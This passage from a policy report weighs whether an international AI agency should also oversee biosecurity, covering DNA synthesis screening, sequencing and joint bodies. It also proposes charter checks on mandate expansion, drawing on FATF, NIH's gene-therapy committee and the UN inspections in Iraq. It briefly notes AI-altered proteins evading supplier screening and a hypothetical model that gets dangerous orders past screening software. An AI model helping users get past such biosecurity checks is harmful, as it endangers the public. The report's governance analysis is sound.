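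The agency's role should therefore be limited to the training run. Its inspectors could ask whether a developer obtained restricted data lawfully and followed the conditions attached to it. Biologists and health authorities should decide which data to restrict, through national research funders for now and through WHO's system if states complete it and want it used for this.

### Synthesis orders

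Someone who has designed a dangerous sequence still has to obtain the DNA or RNA, so synthesis has a strong causal link to the AI danger. Synthesis is also the hardest of the four cases.

AI can also weaken the screening. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that suppliers' software had missed some AI-altered versions of known harmful proteins. They worked with the suppliers and software makers to correct most of the problem before publishing. Screening software now has to keep up with AI design tools, and the Atlantic Council calls for both adaptive screening and the evaluation of AI models.

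Knowledge of AI models would help with that work, but it would not make the agency a competent regulator of DNA suppliers. Auditors check how a supplier's staff identify customers, place test orders to see whether the staff notice them, and make sure the supplier keeps records. None of this involves chips or training runs. The agency would have to deal with biotechnology companies and their customers, many of whom never use the AI models it monitors.

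The absence of an international regulator is a better argument for extending the agency's remit. If no other body acts, suppliers in countries without rules will keep accepting orders that other suppliers would refuse. An existing AI agency could begin work years before a new treaty produced an alternative. Path dependence gives an existing body this advantage, which could be decisive in an emergency.

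But states can begin regulating suppliers without an international inspectorate. A state can partly protect itself by requiring its researchers to buy only from companies that screen, wherever those companies are. The European and American proposals work largely through such national rules, and an international standard could make the rules compatible. The AI agency should warn the people who write the standard when a new model can defeat it, and leave licensing and audits to biological regulators.

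The verdict would change if governments tried that approach and large suppliers stayed outside it, because states might then have a case for international licensing of synthesis. They would still have to decide whether an AI agency or a biological one should run it. Kazakhstan's proposed agency, if it existed by then, would have more suitable staff than an AI agency.

### Sequencing machines and laboratories

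An agency for AI can work because advanced computing is concentrated. About 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems is in the United States and China, so an agreement between their governments would bring most of it under inspection. Large clusters also use a lot of electricity and need buildings that satellites can see.

Sequencing is spread across most of the world. WHO found in January 2022 that 68 per cent of countries could sequence the COVID-19 virus, up from 54 per cent ten months earlier. Illumina, the largest manufacturer of sequencers, has sold machines in well over 100 countries, and more than 20,000 are in use. Some sequencers made by its competitor Oxford Nanopore weigh about 100 grams and plug into a laptop.

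Inspecting every Illumina sequencer once a year would take more than 20,000 visits, over six times the number of field verification activities the IAEA carried out in 2024. Inspectors would still miss sequencers small enough to carry in a pocket.

The visits would also discover very little. The same machine can sequence a tumour, a wheat plant or a virus, and sequencing a virus does not produce one. A weapons programme might use a sequencer, but almost every modern hospital laboratory uses one too. Inspectors could not tell the two apart by examining the machine, and a state with something to hide could send its samples elsewhere.

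The burden of inspection would fall on hospitals and veterinary services, many of them in poor countries that have only recently acquired sequencing machines. If owning a machine meant being inspected, some might refuse the kind of help the IAEA gives, and outbreaks could go unnoticed for longer.

There is no good case for giving an AI agency control over pathogen sequencing. It could offer a service, such as software for analysing sequences. Even that is doubtful, because WHO, the FAO, WOAH and the IAEA already support sequencing laboratories, and a fifth organisation would give them more paperwork.

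### The case for a joint body

Supporters of a joint body can point out that biological risks and other AI risks can come from the same models. A single model may be able to write software, explain a laboratory method and interpret biological data. Its developer does not build separate biological and general versions, so a government that wants to prevent misuse has to regulate the whole model.

Separate AI and biology agencies might each see only part of a danger. An AI inspector could discover that a new model is unusually good at designing proteins without knowing whether DNA suppliers would flag orders for the DNA that encodes them. If a biological inspector noticed a strange DNA order, they might not know that a model released last week had made such designs easy. Staff who worked together could combine these observations quickly, while two agencies might need weeks to agree on what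 they could share.

Biological diplomacy is slow, which strengthens the argument for putting pathogen sequencing under an AI agency. A biological inspectorate may not exist until the mid-2030s, so the agency's designers cannot assume they will have one as a partner. Waiting for one could leave the most dangerous combination of technologies without international supervision.

Parts of this argument have prominent support. The Atlantic Council argues that AI is not confined to one sector because it speeds up work in biology, chemistry and other fields at almost the same time. In September 2026, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the American and Chinese presidents to begin work on AI and bioweapons together. But neither calls for one international agency over both fields. The Atlantic Council commission's recommendations are for the United States, working with industry and international partners,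 and NTI asks the two presidents to lead. Bostrom's argument for a general capacity to govern dangerous technologies comes closer, though his practical suggestions for biology concern biological institutions.

### The case for separate bodies linked by agreement

The danger that AI and pathogen sequencing share is mostly in the AI models, and an AI agency can regulate those without also regulating the rest of biology. It can hire biologists to test the models, just as an aviation regulator employs doctors to examine pilots without running hospitals.

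Separate bodies also protect cooperation that depends on trust. The IAEA's veterinary laboratories might send fewer samples if the agency could use them as evidence. A joint body for AI and pathogen sequencing would face the same problem, even if its rules kept the two staffs apart.

The two fields also need different members. An AI agency might begin with the few countries that have large computing clusters, while biological governance needs almost every country, because an outbreak can begin anywhere. The United States belongs to the BWC but has left WHO. A joint body would have to settle these differences before it could act in either field, and a dispute over vaccines could delay AI inspections.

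Governments that have taken a position on biological institutions mostly favour a separate body. In its 2024 statement, the United States asked for a self-governing body with a distinct mandate. Singapore wanted operational independence, and Kazakhstan has drafted plans for a separate agency that would work through partnerships. Their support is indirect, however, because they were all discussing biology and health and weren't choosing between a separate body and a joint one with AI.

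Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, rejects the starting point that both sides share, calling proposals for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The record of the BWC talks gives his view a good deal of support. National rules on AI models and DNA suppliers are therefore worth having whether or not states create either agency, and none of the four verdicts requires governments to wait.

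Separate bodies are the better design because only the AI models pass the test. Separation would slow the exchange of information between them, but a written agreement could reduce the delay. The AI agency would promise to report, within a fixed number of days, any model that defeats current DNA screening. The biological body would advise on which data are dangerous and lend experts for tests. Neither body could use the other's information to inspect or accuse a state unless that state consented or the body's own members made a separate decision to allow it.

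Agreements between agencies need careful wording. In 1959 WHO and the IAEA promised to consult each other before starting programmes in which the other had a substantial interest. Critics have claimed for decades that this gave the IAEA a veto over research on radiation and health, which WHO denies. An agreement on AI and biology should state that either agency may publish its scientific findings without the other's approval.

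At present the AI agency would have no suitable biological body to sign an agreement with, because the BWC's small support unit could not assess a technical warning at short notice. Until members create something larger, the agency could send its warnings to national biosecurity offices and WHO. If states approve the BWC's scientific advice mechanism in 2027, that mechanism could take over the biological side. This temporary gap is a reason to strengthen the biological institutions. It would justify giving the AI agency a short-term duty to pass on warnings, but not permanent power over laboratories it does not know how to inspect.

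## Choosing the checks on expansion

If members give an AI agency a short-term duty to pass on biological warnings, it could still have that duty decades later, along with new staff and new powers. Members can't rely on courts to prevent this, because courts seldom get to apply the principle of speciality. Members have to write checks into the charter, and every check will also delay or block some expansions they would have wanted.

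### How many members must agree

Suppose an agency has 120 members and 90 of them vote on a proposed new power.

| Rule | Support needed | Share of all members | Members it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting | 46 | 38% | All 120 |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 60 | 50% | All 120 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 80 | 67% | All 120 |
| Opt-in protocol | 50 ratifications, in this example | 42% | Only those 50 |

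If 90 of a body's 120 members attend a vote, a simple majority of those present lets 46 governments impose a new power on the other 74. Requiring two-thirds of all members, or 80 votes, prevents this, but it also makes every absence count as a vote against. With 30 members absent, 11 of those present can defeat the proposal by withholding their support. Poor countries with small delegations miss many meetings, so a useful power could fail because some members can't afford to travel. Letting absent members vote in writing would reduce this problem.

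A rule requiring approval from two-thirds of all members would have changed at least one decision. In 2018, 82 of the OPCW's 193 members voted to give it the power to name attackers. The rule would have required 129 votes, so the proposal would have failed. That would have protected the 111 states that did not vote for the new power, but it would also have helped the attackers in Syria.

A count of members also doesn't show where the inspections would take place. Eighty governments could vote to inspect large computing clusters even if none of them had one on its territory. Shipping treaties often add a second condition to deal with this. The 2004 convention on ships' ballast water needed ratification by 30 states that together had 35 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. It took effect only in 2017, because states with large fleets were slow to join.

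An opt-in protocol protects objectors best, since it binds only the members that ratify it. The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol works this way, and by 2025 more than 140 states had one in force. Iran never ratified its protocol and stopped applying it in 2021, so the agency lost access in a country where many governments most wanted it. Opt-in protocols therefore work best when each state's participation is useful by itself. Audits of DNA suppliers in 50 countries would make those suppliers safer even if other countries stayed out, but a ban on training certain AI systems in the same 50 countries might only move the training elsewhere.

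A simple majority is enough for service expansion, because governments can decline services such as training courses. Control expansion should require two-thirds of all members, or an opt-in protocol if the power would still be useful even if many states did not join.

### Expiry dates and the Financial Action Task Force

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless members renew it. It is meant to stop powers from lasting longer than they are needed, but it requires repeated negotiations and creates some uncertainty for staff. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which Trager proposes as a model for an AI body, operated under fixed-term mandates for about thirty years. LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* notes that its ministers had to specifically decide to continue it each time a mandate ended.

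FATF at first concentrated on the proceeds of drug trafficking, and its work then grew in four steps.

| Date | Addition | Mandate in force at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Proceeds of serious crimes other than drug trafficking | 1994–1999 |
| October 2001 | Financing of terrorism | 1999–2004 |
| 2008 | Financing of weapons of mass destruction | 2004–2012 |
| October 2018 | Virtual assets, such as Bitcoin | 2012–2020 |

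All four additions came in the middle of a term, so the expiry date did not delay any of them. There is also no public sign that ministers used a renewal to remove a subject. The terms grew from five years to eight.

The last fixed term included a review, which began in 2016. FATF (2019) told the G20 that the purpose was to strengthen its institutional basis, governance and legal status, so the review was unlikely to cover whether the body had grown too much. In April 2019 the ministers made the mandate open-ended from 2020. FATF (2019) said the threats were enduring and needed sustained political commitment.

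Renewal may have restrained FATF in ways that left no record, because officials who knew that ministers would soon review their work might have dropped weak proposals before anyone saw them. In a speech proposing the open-ended mandate, FATF's leadership recommended that ministers meet every four years, but the ministers chose to meet every two. The clearest restraint came from two outside bodies, the IMF and the World Bank, which in 2002 made FATF suspend new rounds of its blacklist for a year as a condition of helping to assess countries.

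Renewal was a weak check partly because the expiry date applied to the whole organisation. If the mandate had lapsed, work against money laundering would have ended along with everything added later, and no minister wanted that. A government could have asked to remove a single subject, but FATF works by consensus, so any member that valued the subject could have blocked its removal.

The *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) still lets FATF take on a new task only where it has "a particular additional contribution to make" and can avoid duplicating what others do. But FATF's own members judge whether a task qualifies. Before 2020, FATF would have ended unless ministers acted. Ministers now review the mandate "as necessary", and FATF continues by default. At their April 2026 meeting, they chose to concentrate on fraud, according to the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action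 Task Force* (2026). This fits FATF's original field fairly well, because fraud produces money that criminals need to launder.

An expiry date can end a power, as it did when Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team in Syria. How well an expiry date restrains a body depends largely on how many states it takes to block renewal. A state that can block renewal alone may do so to protect an ally, but members will usually renew if the only way to refuse is to shut down the whole organisation.

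A better design gives each added power its own expiry date and requires the same vote to renew it as to create it. In the 120-member agency, a control power would then end if 41 members withheld their support, and the rest of the agency's work would continue.

### Limits on reusing information

An inspectorate can expand its role without any new right of entry by using the information it already holds for a new purpose. A data barrier prevents this by restricting information to the purpose for which the inspectorate collected it.

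The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not yet entered into force, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna already operates a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. The network also records earthquakes, and it detected the one off Sumatra on 26 December 2004 that caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The organisation's members received the data, but they had made no arrangement to send it directly to tsunami warning centres.

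At a special session in March 2005, about ten weeks after the disaster, members allowed the staff to share data with warning centres on a trial basis. They approved a lasting arrangement in November 2006, and Japan signed the first formal agreement in 2008. The decision specified tsunami warning as the purpose and limited the recipients to centres recognised by UNESCO's oceanographic commission.

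The barrier probably caused few deaths in 2004, because the Indian Ocean had no system for using such data to warn people on the beaches. But members took a long time, nearly two years, to approve a use that hardly anyone opposed. They moved faster after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, agreeing within about a week to share radiation measurements with the IAEA and WHO.

Having no effective barrier can be worse. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. That December, the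 Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

Laboratories and AI developers would have similar fears, because inspectors could learn trade secrets as well as military ones. A strict barrier makes them more willing to cooperate. But its drafters should list in advance the few urgent uses that need no further vote, such as warning people of an immediate danger to life.

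### Control of money

Voting on the budget gives members a second say on work they have already approved. They can keep a new programme small, or delay it until the staff explain what it will cost. A separate budget for each programme also shows whether a new subject is taking money from the original mission, as may have happened at the IMF.

Opponents of a programme do not always have the votes to cut its funding, because a coalition large enough to approve a power can usually fund it as well. When the UN General Assembly adopted its 2026 budget, it voted 84 to 14 against a Russian amendment on funds for carrying out certain Human Rights Council resolutions. It also voted 80 to 20 against a Cuban amendment on the adviser for the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states must protect people from mass atrocities (United Nations, 2025).

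General cuts are less precise. The same budget reduced the UN's resources by about 15 per cent and abolished 2,900 posts. The American representative said the budget directed money to "core mandates", according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* (2025). But an overall reduction doesn't specify which work is core, so a popular new programme may survive while an older duty loses its staff.

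Donors can bypass budget limits with earmarked gifts. The IAEA's founders anticipated part of this problem in Article XIV of the Statute, which puts voluntary contributions into a general fund that the Board may spend with the General Conference's approval. In practice, the agency also accepts money for named projects, including ZODIAC.

A vote can still limit what a donor achieves. In 2006 NTI, a private charity, offered the IAEA $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, to create a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose fuel supplies were cut off. The offer depended on governments adding another $100 million and on the agency approving the plan. The Board did not approve it until December 2010. The delay gave governments time to argue over the terms, though NTI had put the subject on their agenda.

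A cap on gifts to the whole organisation is easy to evade. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year and its charter limits gifts to 10 per cent of that. A donor could give $5 million to a new biology programme with no other income. That is only half of what the charter allows, but it would pay for the entire programme. The limit should therefore apply to each programme.

The right limit also depends on the kind of power. Voluntary contributions suit services, as they did with ZODIAC, but are dangerous for control because a rich state could fund extra inspections of its rivals. Compulsory dues should pay for all inspections, even if that means fewer of them.

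Rules like these are hard to keep when members are reluctant to pay. WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in stages to half of its core budget by 2030–31, because dues had been covering less than a fifth. FATF's ministers promised to increase core funding but continued to welcome voluntary contributions (FATF 2024). Financial controls also don't limit growth that doesn't follow donations, such as the increase in climate jobs that Liu studied.

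### Evaluators, courts and ombudspersons

An independent evaluator can look for growth that members have overlooked or that nobody wants to raise. In 2024, the IMF's evaluation office, which reports to the Fund's board rather than its management, reviewed the Fund's move into subjects such as climate and gender and called for clearer principles on when to take up a new subject. The review came roughly nine years after those subjects began to spread through the Fund's papers. An evaluator would have more influence if the charter required a report before each renewal.

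A body's powers can harm people and companies that have no vote in it. National courts rarely help them, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' case because the UN was immune.

Courts can sometimes review the laws that carry out an international decision. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the freeze violated his rights because he had not seen the evidence against him and could not answer it. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson for people on the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect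 after 60 days unless the responsible committee rejects it by consensus or a member refers the case to the full Security Council.

Kadi came off the list in 2012, as have most people who have completed the ombudsperson's process. The process is a fairly strong remedy for wrongful listing, but it requires investigators, access to secret evidence and, in Kadi's case, years of litigation. It also does little to limit a mandate, because the ombudsperson reviews individual cases and can't ask whether the Council should keep such a list. An agency that licenses DNA suppliers or restricts AI developers would need a similar office, but its members would still need the other checks.

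### The UN's review of accumulated mandates

The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) examined what happens when members keep adding tasks and seldom remove them. It counted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946. Over 85 per cent of the mandates still active had no instructions on review or termination. Even when a mandate had such instructions, members tended to renew it by default, which the report calls "inertia". Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects had been over 80 per cent identical to the previous version.

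Members first tried to clear out old mandates in 1954. In a review that started in 2006, they went through the mandates one at a time, which proved unmanageable. The 2025 report therefore concentrated on general rules and proposed, among other things, putting expiry clauses in new resolutions.

On 31 March 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) by 168 votes to 4. RTP's *Aprovada resolução que dá continuidade às reformas das Nações Unidas* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia. Anyone proposing a new mandate must now circulate a short note on its purpose, likely cost and overlap with existing work. Members also agreed to include a review clause in every new or renewed mandate, and encouraged reviews every three to five years.

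They were more cautious about ending mandates. Clauses that retire a mandate are required only "as appropriate", and existing mandates remain valid until staff complete them, they expire or members decide otherwise. The planned review of old mandates also leaves out any that created an institution, so it would not cover a dedicated body founded by the General Assembly unless members agreed to include it. The IAEA and the OPCW are legally separate from the UN, so the resolution is at most an example for them to follow.

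A working group has until 30 April 2027 to finish the details. On 29 May 2026 it issued the United Nations' *AHWG Templates and Model Clauses* (2026) for drafters. The next stage will be hard, as a United Nations transcript of a June meeting shows. Nepal, speaking for the least developed countries, argued that members should fund an underfunded mandate rather than retire it. Its group wanted to protect mandates on trade, climate and development. Any old mandate may have similar defenders, and other members may find it easier to leave the mandate alone than to offend them.

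The resolution did not retire any mandates. The group was supposed to agree on criteria for retirement by the end of August, but as of 1 October the last meeting on the United Nations list of its meetings was on 16 July. The new rules may slow the growth of mandates by making proposals more careful, but it is doubtful that they will reduce the existing number, given how earlier attempts ended.

### A model clause

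The following clause combines the checks that have some evidence behind them. The numbers suit the invented agency of 120 members.

1. Before members vote on a new field or power, the agency shall publish a written finding on the danger, the evidence for it, the cost, and why no other body is better placed to act.
2. The agency shall send the finding to every international body already working in the field. Each may reply within 60 days, and the agency shall publish the replies.
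3. A majority of members voting may approve a service that states can refuse. Any power to inspect, license, restrict or accuse requires the approval of two-thirds of all members. A service that carries a duty to accept inspection counts as such a power.
4. The agency may use information only for the purpose for which it collected it, unless two-thirds of all members approve another use.
5. Each new service or power ends after five years unless members renew it by the same vote that created it. They shall vote on each one separately, after an independent evaluation.

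The written finding could be organized around the seven questions of the extension test. Staff who want the new work may write a one-sided finding, so the clause also lets other bodies respond in public, but gives them no veto. Members should require two-thirds of all members to amend the clause, since otherwise a smaller majority could remove it and then add the new power.

ZODIAC would probably have passed under this clause. Before the launch, the agency would have had to consult WHO and the animal health organisation formally and publish its analysis of countries' needs, which might have delayed the project by a few months during a pandemic. Members would then have voted again in 2025 on whether the project was working. The proposal to let the OPCW name attackers would have failed, as it would under any rule requiring two-thirds of all members. Anyone who thinks that power was worth having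 has a reason to object to the clause, and might prefer a rule requiring two-thirds of those voting.

### When delay is the danger

Suppose the invented agency is responsible for AI, and its inspectors discover that a model anyone can download helps users get dangerous orders past DNA suppliers' screening software. Some suppliers are in countries with no screening rules. The agency wants to tell all suppliers about the weakness and to require them to hold certain orders until software companies fix it.

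If staff need 30 days to write the finding, other bodies then have 60 days to reply, and members then need 30 days' notice of a meeting, the earliest vote is 120 days away, and someone could place many orders in that time.

The data barrier would cause trouble even sooner. Although a warning is only a service, paragraph 4 would forbid the inspectors to tell the suppliers about the weakness because they learned of it while checking an AI developer. This is the same problem as in the tsunami case, and one more sentence would solve it: "The agency may always share what others need to prevent an immediate danger to life, and shall report to members within seven days that it has done so."

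An order to hold shipments is control, so it needs a separate emergency power:

6. If waiting for a vote under paragraph 3 would probably cost many lives, 14 of the 20 members of the Executive Council may approve a power for 60 days and renew it once. They may not approve it again on the same facts. When the power ends, the agency shall delete the information it collected under it, unless members have approved the power under paragraph 3.

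The two periods add up to 120 days, enough to complete the ordinary procedure. If the emergency power lasted only 30 days, as the Director-General's does in MIRI's draft, the Council would face pressure to keep extending it before other members could vote. The power would still have limited use here because the agency has no staff who audit DNA suppliers. National regulators could act faster in their own countries, so the order would matter mainly in countries that have no such regulators.

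Fourteen governments, less than 12 per cent of the membership, could misuse emergency powers by describing an ordinary problem as an emergency to avoid the higher vote. Members could require the Council to publish its evidence and let a majority of all members, voting in writing, cancel the power at any time.

Time limits can also fail. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's temporary recommendations in an emergency expire after three months unless it extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second yearly Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending its recommendations more than eleven years later. The recommendations are only advice, and polio remains a serious threat, so the extensions may have done little harm, but a binding power extended for that long would in effect be permanent.

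The ban on approving a power twice "on the same facts" is vulnerable for the same reason, since a new model or a new outbreak can always count as a new fact. A fixed limit would be harder to evade. The charter could allow the Council no more than 120 days of emergency control over any one industry in a two-year period, whatever the reason. But a second, genuine emergency in the same industry would then have to wait for the full vote.

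## Recognising and reversing an expansion that has gone wrong

Members who adopt a clause like this will still sometimes approve work that they later regret. They can withdraw a single power if they notice the mistake early, but if they notice it late they may have to choose between closing the whole body and leaving it.

### Signs of failure

An expansion can take money and staff away from the work a body was founded to do, which shows when the original programme shrinks while newer ones grow. WHO budgeted $228 million for outbreaks and crises in 2014–15, down from $469 million in the previous two years, while its budget for non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes, rose from $264 million to $318 million. Ebola broke out in West Africa in the first months of 2014, and WHO responded slowly. But non-communicable diseases are well within WHO's charter, and donors had cut its income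 after the financial crisis, so a wider agenda was at most part of the cause.

A large funder can come to decide what a programme works on. Members should look for a programme that gets most of its money from one source and changes its plans when that source does. In a memo leaked in 2008, Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, complained that Gates Foundation grants were binding leading malaria scientists into a group with an interest in defending one another's work. He feared WHO would lose the independent reviews it needed for its advice. The foundation replied that it encouraged outside review. One official's complaint proves little, but members could have checked it by asking who had paid for the studies behind WHO's recommendations.

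Governments may use information that inspectors collected for another purpose. They seldom admit it, so the first sign is usually a leak or an accusation from the inspected state. Both occurred in Iraq, where the United States used UN inspections to eavesdrop on the country's military.

Extra reviews can also delay harmless research. The sign is that reviewers rarely change a project, or only repeat another office's questions. This eventually happened with American reviews of gene therapy.

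Finally, members may stop cooperating or leave. Late dues, missed meetings and unanswered requests are early signs. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. The commission's 1946 treaty aimed to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way, but in 1982 its members voted to halt commercial whaling. Japan argued that the commission had abandoned half of its purpose. Supporters of the ban could reply that the treaty let members set catch limits, including limits of zero.

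### The American gene therapy committee

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Nobody knew whether a spliced microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to advise on the risks. The committee drafted safety guidelines, which NIH published in 1976 and applied to every institution that took its money for such research.

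The RAC's move into medicine was decided openly. In 1982 a presidential commission called for more oversight of the ethics of gene therapy, in which doctors put genetic material into a patient's cells to treat a disease. NIH responded in 1984 with a subcommittee on human gene therapy, which drew up more than 100 questions for researchers to answer. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), this system was in place well before anyone proposed a human trial. The RAC approved its first trial in 1988.

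Each trial also needed approval from a local ethics board, a local biosafety committee and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. By the early 1990s, many proposals resembled ones the RAC had already reviewed. NIH and the FDA agreed in 1995 that the FDA would take the lead, and in 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the RAC. Public resistance saved it, but it lost its power to approve trials and could only advise.

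In 1999 a teenage volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. It then emerged that many researchers had been reporting serious side effects to the FDA but not to NIH. The two agencies built a shared public database, which opened in 2004 and covered more than 1,000 trials by 2013. Gelsinger's death strengthened the case for the RAC, because the committee could compare side effects across trials and was the only reviewer that met in public.

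Even so, the committee examined a falling share of trials in public.

| Period | Share of submitted trials that the RAC reviewed in public |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 100% |
| 2002 | 37% |
| 2012 | 20% |
| 2016 to August 2018 | About 1% (3 of 275) |

The drop after 2012 followed a review that NIH had commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies. The reviewers found that many of the original fears had not come true. Gene therapy had not created infectious organisms, for example, or accidentally altered the genes that patients pass on to their children. The National Academies' summary calls the layers of oversight "arguably redundant". The reviewers recommended public review only for trials that other bodies could not review adequately and that involved something new, such as an untested way of delivering genes or a little-known side effect. NIH could make an exception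 for trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) also objected to the RAC choosing its own cases. It called the RAC a "self-perpetuating body" because the committee both selected trials and reviewed them. It said the NIH director should select the trials, in consultation with the local boards.

According to NIH figures reported by RAPS (2018), a society for regulatory specialists, the RAC had reviewed only three of 275 trials since NIH changed the rules in 2016. NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) cited the small number of reviews as a reason to end them. It added that researchers were sending the same documents to NIH and the FDA, which no other field of clinical research had to do.

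The duplication was real, but the count of three shows only that NIH rarely saw a need for public review under its new criteria, not that the other 272 trials would have gained nothing from it. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that RAC members might have chosen more trials if NIH had let them. At the 2012 rate, they would have chosen about 55 of the 275.

NIH received 43 comments, few of which wholly supported or opposed the plan. Some critics said that gene editing had brought new unknowns, and others said that local biosafety committees lacked the expertise to work alone. In its final notice, NIH (2019) replied that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of this one field. The change took effect on 26 April 2019.

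No new body took over the reviews, and the FDA, the ethics boards and the biosafety committees continued their existing work. NIH stopped updating the shared database and referred people to ClinicalTrials.gov, a general register of trials that holds less detail on gene therapy. Young reports that the change also ended federal review of trials before they reached the local biosafety committees. The main loss was public discussion, because the remaining reviewers meet in private. In *Sunset on the RAC*, the bioethicists Kahn and Mastroianni called the plan a significant departure from more than 40 years of special national oversight.

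NIH kept the committee but renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). It now had a smaller part in controlling research, because it could no longer review individual trials, but it could advise on any emerging biotechnology.

Some commenters in 2018 had correctly warned that the committee would be less secure if only its charter, and not NIH's research guidelines, described its functions. The charter's sunset clause ended the committee every two years unless officials renewed it. In May 2025 the NIH director told members that the committee would close, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, a critical survey for the campaign group Public Citizen, dates the termination to June 2025 and gives cost-cutting as the official reason. The committee cost about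 $421,000 a year, including staff. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* nevertheless shows a charter filed in September 2025. Officials may have renewed the charter only so that the committee could hold its last meeting that autumn, since federal advisory committees need a current charter to meet.

Ending the RAC's reviews was easier than it would have been for an international body, whose members would have had to agree among themselves. NIH had never turned its guidelines into formal regulations, so it could change them with a public notice, and only about eight months passed between the proposal and the final decision.

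### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN commissions for Iraq covered several fields from the start, so they are a better test of a joint body than of a gradual expansion. The first, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), was set up in 1991. Its mandate, reproduced by ProCon, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM also had to monitor Iraq afterwards and help the IAEA deal with the country's nuclear programme.

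Combining the fields worked well because the weapons programmes were connected. A chemical or biological weapon needs something to carry it, so missile specialists could help their colleagues estimate how many weapons Iraq had filled. In 1998 inspectors took new samples from the remains of missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed. UNMOVIC (2005), a report by the successor commission, explains that these warheads mattered to the missile, chemical and biological teams. Some samples contained breakdown products of VX, a nerve agent. Tests of other samples in France and Switzerland were less clear, but purchase records and site inspections also pointed to VX work that Iraq had not declared.

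The biologists also used purchase records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. After four years of denials, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme.

These successes depended on unusual conditions. One government ran all the weapons programmes, so the inspectors could follow the same officials and suppliers from one programme to another. The Security Council had also imposed the inspections on a defeated country. UNMOVIC's own *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that the inspectors' right to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for later inspections. A joint agency for AI and biology would usually watch unrelated companies and laboratories, with much weaker powers.

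UNSCOM's weakness was that it depended on governments. The UN has no intelligence service, so the commission borrowed inspectors, aerial photographs and listening equipment from member states. In 1996 its staff began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding evidence. The American eavesdropping that newspapers reported in January 1999 relied partly on equipment hidden in the commission's monitoring system. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any government.

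By then the inspectors had already left. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return for almost four years. The eavesdropping made it much harder to argue that Iraq should readmit them, but the breakdown had other causes too. The Arms Control Association explains that China, France and Russia had already become less willing to enforce the inspections because of repeated confrontations, the suffering that sanctions reportedly caused, and lost trade.

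UNSCOM's replacement, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), employed its own inspectors. The Council also supervised it more closely, which led the Washington Institute to warn that it could succeed only while the political climate in the Council was supportive.

UNMOVIC inspected sites in Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 to March 2003. It carried out more than 700 inspections, supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The American-led team that searched after the invasion also found none. The reforms had therefore produced sound inspections, but the governments planning the invasion did not wait for them to finish.

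### What closing UNMOVIC lost

UNMOVIC continued for four years after its inspectors left Iraq. Its staff studied satellite images, tracked equipment that had left the country and organised the archives, on a budget that the Arms Control Association put at about $12 million a year. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* describes it as having no substantial functions in this period. Security Council members could not agree on how to close it, including whether to preserve its inspection experience, for instance through a roster of experts.

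On 29 June 2007 the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). The Arms Control Association reported that UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, warned that day that more than 350 missile engines and 7,900 items with both civilian and military uses might remain in Iraq. Iraq still had scientists and technicians who knew how to make weapons.

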